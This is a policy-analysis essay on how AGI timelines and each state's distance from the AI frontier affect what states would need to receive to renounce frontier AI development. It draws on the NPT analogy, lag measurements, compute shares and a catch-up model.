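# How AGI timelines change what states would need to be paid to forgo frontier AI

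## What a state gives up when it renounces frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest, and Chinese developers are some months behind. A state that renounces frontier AI makes a binding promise not to develop such models, but it may still use models that others build unless the agreement rules that out too. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that include such a promise, mostly because they fear that very advanced AI could escape human control or help people build weapons. What a state would want in return depends on how far it is behind the leaders and how soon it expects the technology to reach its most consequential stage.

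That stage is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates. This spread is called an AGI timeline, and it is usually summarized by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A timeline is short if its median is a few years away and long if it is decades away.

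AGI matters to countries that are behind because they may be unable to catch up once another country builds it. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, expects strong winner-take-all tendencies, so that the first countries to develop advanced AI could take an outsized share of the gains and make catching up harder for everyone else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how this could happen faster. Once AI systems can do AI research, they may need only months or a few years to produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A country that reached the old frontier after that would have little left to gain. Diffusion, the progress a follower makes by copying the leader or by drawing on its published work, open models or former staff, could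 considerably reduce this disadvantage.

### Why an agreement would reach beyond the US and China

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on much less than a halt, and neither of the two commitments described here limits what anyone may build. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) covers a September deal to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports a November understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions.

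If the United States and China did agree to stop, other states would soon matter. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up, "likely in a couple of years". These are rough figures from late 2025, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because a halt removes the hardest part of catching up, which is that the leaders keep advancing.

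Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case in which the NATO members and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. A country outside the agreement, until now well behind, then buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts constructing buildings to house them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the quickest build of a frontier facility so far took around four. Finke therefore recommends that signatories be able to leave on four months' notice, since otherwise the outsider might pass them while they were still bound by the cap.

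The most likely candidates for the outsider's role are middle powers, which have substantial wealth and institutions but lack the leading AI developers of the US or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of the term. In writing on AI, it mostly refers to advanced economies other than the US and China.

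### The nuclear bargain and its AI descendants

Most proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them (Article II) and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear material (Article III) (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). They kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the other parties promised to share equipment, materials and know-how for it (Article IV). All parties, including the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, promised to negotiate towards disarmament (Article VI). A state may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (Article X). The treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built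 weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too.

Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep advanced chips from states that refuse the terms. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would have every party stop training models above a fixed amount of computation. Parties would get easy access to AI chips, and everyone else would face a presumption of denial. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis of the research organisation GovAI sort what leading states could share into development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds. They observe that conditions on access could draw states into common safety rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only countries with certified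 regulation be allowed to import state-of-the-art chips.

None of these proposals copies the nuclear bargain exactly, and the differences affect what a state would give up. Members of Chips for Peace could keep developing frontier models under safety rules, as could countries in Belfield's scheme. The MIRI draft would have states renounce frontier AI, but the US and China would renounce it too. The NPT let some states keep nuclear weapons while the rest abstained. An AI agreement on that pattern, with American and Chinese companies still building frontier models while other countries promised not to, would require the largest sacrifice from the abstainers, because their rivals would keep what they had given up.

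O'Keefe points out that the analogy is also weak because AI models have a much wider range of beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium. A country could forgo nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations. But the same AI model may write software, speed up drug research and find holes in a neighbour's computer networks, so a state that promised to forgo the dangerous uses would also give up many of the useful ones.

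### Five things a state may lose

A state that renounces frontier AI could lose the chance to develop it, access to other countries' models, part of its domestic industry, some bargaining power, and status. It could lose some of these without losing the others.

The right to develop frontier AI is easily confused with access to it, but a state could sign away that right and still hold a firm guarantee of supply. A state can also lose access overnight without giving up any right to develop, as happened in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Winter-Levy (2026) notes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, the company had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. According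 to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Giving up development can also make a state's access to frontier AI less secure. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that a country without frontier models of its own must choose between dependency, in which it buys from the US or China and accepts the risk of a cut-off, and weakness, in which it buys little and falls behind. On this view, building its own models is partly insurance, so some of what a state would pay to keep the chance to develop them reflects distrust of its supplier. A supply guarantee that the state trusted would therefore lower the payment it needs to renounce development. How much lower depends on what Winter-Levy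 calls the frontier premium, meaning how much more useful the best systems are than open or inexpensive substitutes, because a state loses little from a cut-off when that gap is small.

The effect on domestic industry depends on where negotiators set the limit on training. They would probably define it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Belfield, writing in 2024, put the frontier at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The MIRI draft would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup>, a hundred times lower and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A country could accept the higher limit and still have a national company building models, but the lower limit would shut down much of what such companies do. It would probably hurt a country like South Korea, whose developers had four models on a list of notable models in the first half of 2026 but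 did not match the best American and Chinese systems.

Even a low threshold for frontier AI leaves room for other AI work. The MIRI draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and Brookings considers robotics and industrial AI the most realistic opening for middle powers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out strategies for gaining control over how a country deploys AI, a different aim from building the most capable model.

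A state that renounces frontier AI loses the bargaining power that comes from threatening to build it, but keeps any leverage it has through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and it would remain so after the Netherlands signed. The loss of status is harder to weigh. The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so no other state can gain that status under the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement describes a governing council that consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the US and China. Some governments would mind being excluded more than any loss of revenue.

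This section begins with the chance to develop frontier AI, because timelines affect it most directly. Other states can grant access, industrial support and a seat on a council, so those belong with the question of what to offer. The aim is to find the smallest compensation that would leave a state no worse off for agreeing to forgo frontier AI.

### Why the chance to develop resembles an option

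In finance, a call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something, such as a share, at a set price until a set date. The option has value even when the share trades below the set price, because the share might rise above that price before the option expires. After it expires, the option is worthless, however high the share goes.

A state that has not renounced frontier AI keeps the right to develop it. It may start a programme, pay for the chips, data centres and researchers, and perhaps reach the frontier in time for that to matter. Most states will never do so, but the right still has value to them because circumstances may change. A supplier may cut them off, a cheaper method may appear, or a neighbour may start a programme of its own. A state that promises not to develop frontier AI gives up the right even in circumstances where it would want to use it.

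The right to start a frontier AI programme lapses when the catch-up window closes, which happens once a new programme could no longer reach the frontier before AGI arrives or a cut-off of chips or models blocks it. Whether the window is still open depends on the state's build time, the number of years it would need from today to reach the frontier. If the build time is ten years and AGI is three years away, the right is already close to worthless. If AGI is twenty years away, the same right could be worth a great deal to the same state.

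The comparison with a financial option is imperfect in two ways. A financial option has a fixed expiry date, whereas governments can only guess when AGI will arrive, and their guesses differ. A financial option also usually has a fixed exercise price, whereas the cost of building frontier AI keeps rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of AI chips will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an opposing trend, in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, but this makes it cheaper to match older models, and a follower would still have to catch up with the newest ones.

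A state that may leave an agreement has only suspended its option to develop frontier AI, so the length of the notice period matters a good deal. The NPT's three months would be a small delay. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and lets the other parties use that year to make sure the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. If AGI is near, a right to leave on those terms is of very little use to a state that still has to build its data centres.

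### Two claims about short timelines

The first claim is that when timelines are short, far states, those with a build time of a decade or more, give up almost nothing by renouncing frontier AI. In its strongest form, the argument is that if AGI arrives in a few years, no programme that such a state could start today would finish in time. The state would be selling a right it could never use, and should accept almost any payment for it. Most countries are in this position, so an agreement could recruit them cheaply, and the shorter the timeline, the less it would have to pay. Even Abecassis and colleagues, who want middle powers to build frontier AI, support the premise, writing that mid-sized economies "likely face insurmountable barriers" to developing it on their own.

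The other claim is that short timelines push near-frontier states towards racing. These states, of which the usual examples are the UK, France and the Gulf states, could build frontier AI in only a few years. Such a state can still build it in time, but only if it starts at once, and a year's delay may forfeit the chance for good. A request to renounce would reach the state when it had the most reason to refuse, and the prospect of a treaty might persuade the government to begin before the rules took effect.

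Versions of this second argument are common. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to act before their disadvantages "harden into structural constraints". Winter-Levy warns that countries that wait for total clarity may act too late, and cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a bet that succeeded. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026, follows a European Union that invests too little in AI and is close to breaking up by the end. Caudron disagrees in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, arguing that Europe needs the most useful models more than the most powerful ones, and so has no reason to join the race.

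The strongest of these sources, Abecassis and colleagues, however, are arguing for a joint programme, and they say the cost of staying at the frontier is probably beyond any single middle power, "short of shifting into a war-time type of economy". If that is right, the UK or France alone may be a far state, and only a coalition is near the frontier.

Few sources combine the two claims. Writers on treaties ask how to bring other countries in, and mostly propose chips, shared benefits and sanctions, without working out what each country would lose given how far behind it is and when AGI is expected. Writers on middle powers ask what those countries should build or buy, and seldom consider that someone might pay them to abstain. Finke comes closest, suggesting that the most important nations be modelled as rational actors with numerical beliefs about AI's risks and benefits and about their chances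 of reaching a given capability before others do, but keeps the discussion qualitative "for the sake of simplicity". The numbers such a model needs exist, but in separate places: measurements of how far behind each country is, records of how long data centres take to build and what they cost, and forecasts of when AGI will come.

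## Measuring how far a state is from the frontier

Analysts can't observe a state's build time directly, so they usually infer it from how many months its best model trails the leaders, how much computing power it can use, how much it spends, how many skilled people it has and how secure its chip supply is. These measures can give very different estimates. China, for example, trails the United States by only a few months on standard tests but has received only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022.

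### Months behind on benchmarks

Calendar lag is the delay between the leaders reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. To calculate it, an analyst notes the score of the follower's best model on a set of standard tests, known as benchmarks, and finds the date when a leading model first scored that high. If a follower releases a model in December that matches a score a leader first reached the previous May, the lag is seven months.

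The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

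China has probably moved closer since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, to measure how long open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) took to match the earlier scores of proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Another Chinese company might sell a better model without publishing it, so three months is, if anything, an overestimate of China's lag on those tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That percentage is harder to use because it doesn't show how long the follower would need to close the gap.

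Converting points into months can also mislead. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch's index, which Epoch AI translates into four months. But Epoch AI measured a pace of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace eight points would be nearly seven months. The frontier seems to have sped up, so a state's lag could fall from seven months to four even if its gap in points stayed the same.

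The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models roughly four to six months behind where the questions were public, but eight to ten months behind where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, about twice Raschka's general figure. The cyber figure is more relevant to a government that mainly wants AI for defence or intelligence.

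These figures all compare models that outsiders can test. Companies keep some stronger models to themselves or limit who may use them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The real lag is therefore longer, by an amount outsiders cannot know.

Among the middle powers, France has enough data for a rough calculation. Mistral Medium 3, released by the Paris company Mistral AI in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September 2024, so Mistral was about eight months behind. The uncertainty is large because Epoch's range for the Mistral model runs from 124.9 to 136.5. The bottom of that range is roughly the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, which would make the lag more than two years. Mistral also trailed China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model had scored 139.3 in January 2025. These data are a year and a half old, and Mistral may have gained or lost ground since.

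South Korea's ministry of science counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to Brookings. The AI Index lists 50 American and 30 Chinese models, so the totals depend on who compiles the list and when. These counts show how many teams can build a respectable model, but they don't measure how far a country is behind the frontier. Canada has Cohere, a language-model developer, and the UAE has published its Falcon models, but neither country has a lag estimate as well founded as China's. Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American, so both countries were behind, but the index doesn't show by how much.

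Even an accurate lag can mislead about build time, because a follower may be keeping pace by drawing on the leader's work. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, and Epoch estimates that its training took about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147.4. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is more than a hundred times higher, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Better training methods probably account for part of the difference, and diffusion for some of the rest. A state that keeps up through diffusion might stay a few months behind indefinitely and still be unable to take the lead, and it could fall back quickly if the leaders published less or found ways to prevent copying.

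### Why fine-tuning is weak evidence

Calendar lag reflects a state's own ability only if its developers trained the model, and some models with a national label were adapted from models that others had trained.

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts with random values for the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Its staff must collect and clean an enormous amount of text, design the network, and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks or months while parts of the system fail. Fine-tuning starts with the finished weights and adjusts them on a much smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or conversations in Arabic. A small team can do this in days on a handful of chips. The resulting model may be the best in the world at Arabic legal questions, but nearly all its general ability came from the original developer.

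Downloading a model's weights does not reveal how to make them. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers have also released the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. A team that adapts one of these models learns something about running and adjusting large models, but very little about pre-training one.

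Governments still have good reasons to fine-tune. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which summarizes a workshop held in June 2026, predicts that countries will build domestic capacity partly by modifying foreign open models, in case they lose access to foreign AI services. This protection costs little and weakens a supplier's threats. But if Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, a state that relied on them would have no new models to adapt, and its "national" model would fall further behind the frontier. Such a model's lag is Moonshot's lag plus the time the adaptation took.

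An analyst can usually tell whether a developer trained its own model or adapted an existing one by asking whether the developer began from random weights, how many operations the training used, and whether its staff can describe the data and the failed runs. Switzerland would do well on these questions, because a public consortium there trained a national model on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code. This is evidence that Switzerland can train models, though not at the frontier.

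The open-weight lag is also a poor measure of how far the countries that publish the models are from the frontier. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though American companies set the frontier. The lag reflects which models American companies choose to release openly.

### Computing power

Researchers usually measure AI computing power, or compute, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

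Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI chips since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea. Epoch traced the chips through customs records, which works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is rising, and a Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. If China's share stayed near 10%, the rest of the world received only about 12%.

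China's share of the world's AI chips depends on the unit of measurement. The same report puts it at about 18% by number of chips but only about 10% by performance, because many of China's chips are weaker models, partly due to US export controls. *Compute Forecast*, a companion to the fictional scenario Europe 2031, puts China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of power capacity.

Current shares for Europe and the Gulf are harder to find. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together have less computing power than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The Europe 2031 forecast gives Europe around 5% of the total in 2031, China 15%, the United States a little under 70%, and the remaining countries, including the Gulf states, around 11%. This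 projection could easily be wrong, but it does not suggest that Europe is about to catch up.

A state's share of the world's chips can mean the share on its soil, the share its companies own, or the share its developers use. Epoch's customs data approximate the first. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI compute, some of it outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. So a state can have a capable developer but hardly any chips, as long as the developer can rent them. A state can also host a large data center whose chips are used by foreign customers.

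Build time depends on how much compute the state could put behind one programme, and for how long. One per cent of the world total would be about 200,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform the estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations used to train Grok 4 in about ten weeks. A rich middle power with that share could therefore repeat a frontier training run of mid-2025, provided it could take the chips away from the banks, universities and cloud customers using them. It would also need compute for experiments and for serving users, and the frontier would have moved on.

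The number of data centres in a country is a much less useful measure. The AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but most data centres store files and run websites. The number of the largest AI sites is a better guide. In July 2026, Epoch listed more than 60 in operation or under construction, three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). These sites also vary greatly in size. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

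### Money and people

Spending is the easiest measure to find, but it is often misread. Private investment in AI in 2025 came to nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures that Brookings cites. This gap overstates how far China is from the frontier, because the Chinese figure excludes much of the money that the state directs and Chinese developers have found cheaper ways to build models. Revenue may be a better guide to how long a company can keep going. By Epoch's estimate, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

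Middle powers still compare poorly on spending. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion it hopes to raise from private investors. If all seven go ahead, they would get an average of a little over €4 billion each. Governments also tend to announce more than they deliver. The Stanford workshop found a wide gap between countries' AI plans and their capacity to carry them out, with many projects lacking clear funding or technical expertise.

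Expertise may be the hardest of these to measure. The people who matter most are the few who have already taken a large training run from start to finish. No government publishes a count of them, so analysts use proxies such as research papers. China leads on these, with 41% of the top papers in the AI Index. Papers are a fair guide to research strength, but much of what a frontier team knows is never published, such as which data to throw away or how to tell early that a run is going wrong. A state may also train excellent researchers who then work for foreign companies, and they add to its potential but not to what it can do this year. But a government with enough money could hire a dozen experienced people much faster than it could build a data centre.

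### Who can stop the next shipment of chips

A state may have money, engineers and electricity and still depend on a few foreign companies for chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of total AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Chips are also in short supply in 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. It concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips.

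Washington used that leverage in 2025, when it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Japan's Noetra project, which brings together 44 companies and organisations to build models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that the cluster will remain exposed to US jurisdiction even though it will be in Japan and serve Japanese firms.

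China shows how hard it is to escape this dependence. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's total compute, by Epoch's median estimate. No middle power has a domestic supplier like Huawei.

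There is no good index of secure access, so an analyst has to ask who could block the next delivery, on what grounds, and how long the chips already in the country would remain useful. A stockpile delays the effects of a cutoff, but the leaders will be replacing their chips with better ones in the meantime.

### Hosting, funding and control

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of companies headquartered in a country from foreign-owned activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is on Swiss soil. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor location alone establishes government control. A state that neither owns nor directs an asset gives up little by promising not to use it to build frontier AI, though it may still lose jobs and tax revenue.

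In the UK, this distinction can determine whether the country counts as being at the frontier. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 a month later. If an analyst credits Gemini to Britain, the country was at the frontier a year ago. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, supplies its chips and money, and decides what happens to the weights. The US government can also put pressure on Google, as it did on Anthropic when it made the company cut off foreign users in June.

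The UK's main asset is its AI workforce. Several thousand people work on AI in London, some of whom have helped build frontier models, and a British programme could try to recruit them. They would have to leave well-paid jobs and lose access to Google's computing power, and Britain would need to find chips for them. The UK therefore hosts frontier AI but is not currently a developer in its own right, though it could probably become one faster than most countries.

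France has a smaller developer, Mistral, and more control over it. Mistral trains its own models, and in June 2026 it announced plans with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX to expand the Campus AI venture to as much as 3 gigawatts of capacity across France. Mistral is to have priority access, according to *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Of the states in this group, France comes closest to having a national frontier project under way.

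The French position has weak points. The campus is still a plan, much of the capital is Emirati, and Nvidia is both a partner in the venture and its chip supplier. Brookings describes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia hardware, on Microsoft for financing and customers, and on income from selling computing capacity. Such a company might drift towards running data centres, which is safer than training models against competitors with far more money. France can train good models today, but it is much less certain that it can pay for frontier ones.

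The UAE and Saudi Arabia have taken the opposite route and started with data centres. Both have cheap energy and large state funds, and both want to host the world's AI. Under the plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and buys most of its chips from American suppliers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

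The Gulf states own much of the land, the power supply and the capital, and American companies and officials control much of the rest. AGSI notes that the US restrictions that come with American hardware limit whom the Gulf data centres may serve, which is one reason Gulf investors are courting European customers. A government that wanted to turn its campus over to a national frontier project would probably need Washington's consent or risk losing the next delivery of hardware. It would also need researchers, and it has fewer than Britain or France. Rice University's Baker Institute (2026) is right that the Gulf states are "playing a major role" in AI, but they do so mostly as hosts and investors.

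The war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition has also made hosting riskier, as Iranian attacks have hit data centres in the region. In September 2026 the UAE was reportedly reconsidering the design of its main campus, perhaps by spreading it over several sites, although G42 said construction was on schedule. The UAE is also spending more abroad, with a €40 billion package for Germany that includes about a gigawatt of new data centres. Owning part of a French or German campus gives an Emirati fund a financial stake in frontier AI, but not the ability to develop it.

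Vietnam, by contrast, is far from the frontier. Liu and Turobov link Vietnamese firms to one position in the AI supply chain and Vietnamese territory to four, including plants that assemble and test chips for other companies. These plants give the country jobs and a little leverage, but not the means to build a frontier model. Cheap land or electricity would not close much of the gap. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in computing services across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware dominates the cost and sells at world prices. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust are enough to cancel out the advantage of cheap power. A country in this position would have to build almost everything a frontier programme needs, starting with its reputation among lenders and chip suppliers.

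### Placing states by build time

The ranges in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and a reasonable analyst could move most of them by a year or two. They assume that the government makes frontier AI a national priority and that the leaders in AI keep advancing. The low end assumes that the United States keeps selling chips and that recruitment goes well, while the high end assumes problems with one or both. The ranges do not account for the cost of a new project, which could rule out some states.

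| State | Build time from late 2026 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| China (for comparison) | Under 1 to 2 years | About three months behind on general tests, but with a tenth of world compute and weak domestic chip supply |
| France | 2 to 7 years | Trains its own models and has a large campus planned; depends on Nvidia, foreign capital and a small company |
| South Korea | 2 to 7 years | Several capable developers and a leading position in memory chips; models still below the best American and Chinese ones |
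| UK | 3 to 8 years | Experienced researchers in London, but Google owns the leading laboratory and its computing power |
| UAE | 4 to 10 years | Money, energy and large sites; American firms and export licences limit their use, and skilled staff are scarce |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 to 12 years | Similar to the UAE, with a newer national company and less experience of training models |
| Vietnam | More than 10 years | Chip assembly under foreign ownership; no frontier developer, large AI campus or assured chip supply |

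## Estimating how long catching up would take and what it would cost

How long a state needs to reach the frontier depends on how fast its own researchers work, how much it can copy and whether the leaders keep advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines these factors in a short mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built it to estimate how long one of two leading rivals would have to react if the other secretly broke a pause. The follower in the model resembles China far more than France or Saudi Arabia. Applying the model to middle powers extends it beyond its original purpose, and the results are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting dates.

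### Catching a leader that has stopped

The follower advances through its own research, at a speed *a*, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. Its total speed is therefore *a* + δ*G*. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

Suppose the leader halts. The gap now shrinks at the follower's full speed, and the follower slows down as it approaches. It starts at *a* + δ*G* and has slowed to *a* by the time it draws level, when there is nothing left to copy. Its speed decays at the rate δ throughout, so the time this takes is the logarithm of the starting speed over the final speed, divided by δ:

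catch-up time = ln((*a* + δ*G*)/*a*)/δ = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

The ratio *u* compares what the follower gains from copying with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Gan calibrates the model using two guesses from *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for slowing American AI development. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan sets the lag at six months and the catch-up time at 12. A follower that needs 12 months to cover six months of progress must have been relying heavily on copying, and in Gan's calibration 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion.

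The 81% figure is calculated from the two guesses, not measured, and it changes a lot when they do. In the simpler version of the model, where the follower's research speed stays constant, a 12-month catch-up implies that diffusion supplies 94% of progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. The calibration also implies that the follower does very little research of its own, about as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. China's AI chips have about a seventh of the total performance of the United States' chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, so China could do research at more than a third of the American pace. Gan's variations for better-equipped followers suggest that such a country would get about half its progress from diffusion and would catch a halted leader in about eight months.

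The constant-speed version is easier to work by hand. If progress is measured in months of the leader's normal advance, a follower keeping pace six months behind moves at a speed of 1. If *u* is about 3.9, roughly 0.8 of that speed comes from diffusion and 0.2 from the follower's own research, and δ is about 0.133 a month. The catch-up time is then ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months.

If the follower does only a tenth as much research of its own, the ratio *u* rises to 39 and catching up takes about 28 months. The catch-up time grows much less than tenfold because the follower still makes most of its progress by copying. It closes more than four-fifths of the gap in the first year, then takes another 16 months to cover the last month or so of the leader's progress. A government that mainly wants useful AI would care about the first year, while the remaining 16 months matter to one that wants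 the best model in the world.

### Catching a leader that keeps moving

If the leader keeps advancing at speed *v*, the gap stops changing when it reaches (*v* − *a*)/δ, where the leader adds to it as fast as the follower closes it. The follower can overtake the leader only if its own research speed, *a*, is greater than *v*. Otherwise it never catches up, because copying slows as the gap narrows, and it settles at a fixed distance behind.

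This makes a follower's own research much less valuable than one might expect. With the same numbers, a follower that keeps up its research settles six months behind, and one that abandons it settles 7.5 months behind. The extra lag is *a*/δ, or 1.5 months. This is a fraction *a*/*v* of the 7.5-month gap, or a fifth here. The fraction would be smaller for a state that does less research.

| Follower, starting six months behind | Leader halts | Leader keeps moving |
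|---|---|---|
| Own research supplies a fifth of its speed | Catches up in 12 months | Settles 6 months behind |
| Own research cut to a tenth of that | Catches up in 28 months | Settles 7.4 months behind |
| No research of its own | About 1.2 months behind after a year; never quite catches up | Settles 7.5 months behind |
| Original research, but diffusion half as fast | Catches up in 16 months | Settles 12 months behind |

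If these numbers are roughly right, a state with a small research programme gives up little by renouncing frontier AI, because it was never going to reach a moving frontier and most of what it had came from copying. This is a second reason to think that states far behind would need little payment to renounce frontier AI, and it applies even if AGI is decades away.

It rests on two conditions. The first is that the state can still benefit from diffusion after it signs. In Gan's model, the follower uses copied methods to build better models of its own. A state that has renounced frontier training cannot do this and can only use models that others sell or publish, so it is as far behind the frontier as those models are.

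The second condition is that copying stays as easy as it has been. Halving the diffusion rate doubles both the settled gap, from six months to 12, and what a state loses by abandoning its own research, from 1.5 months to three. American companies have reasons to make copying harder. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Secrecy aimed at China would slow copying by everyone else too.

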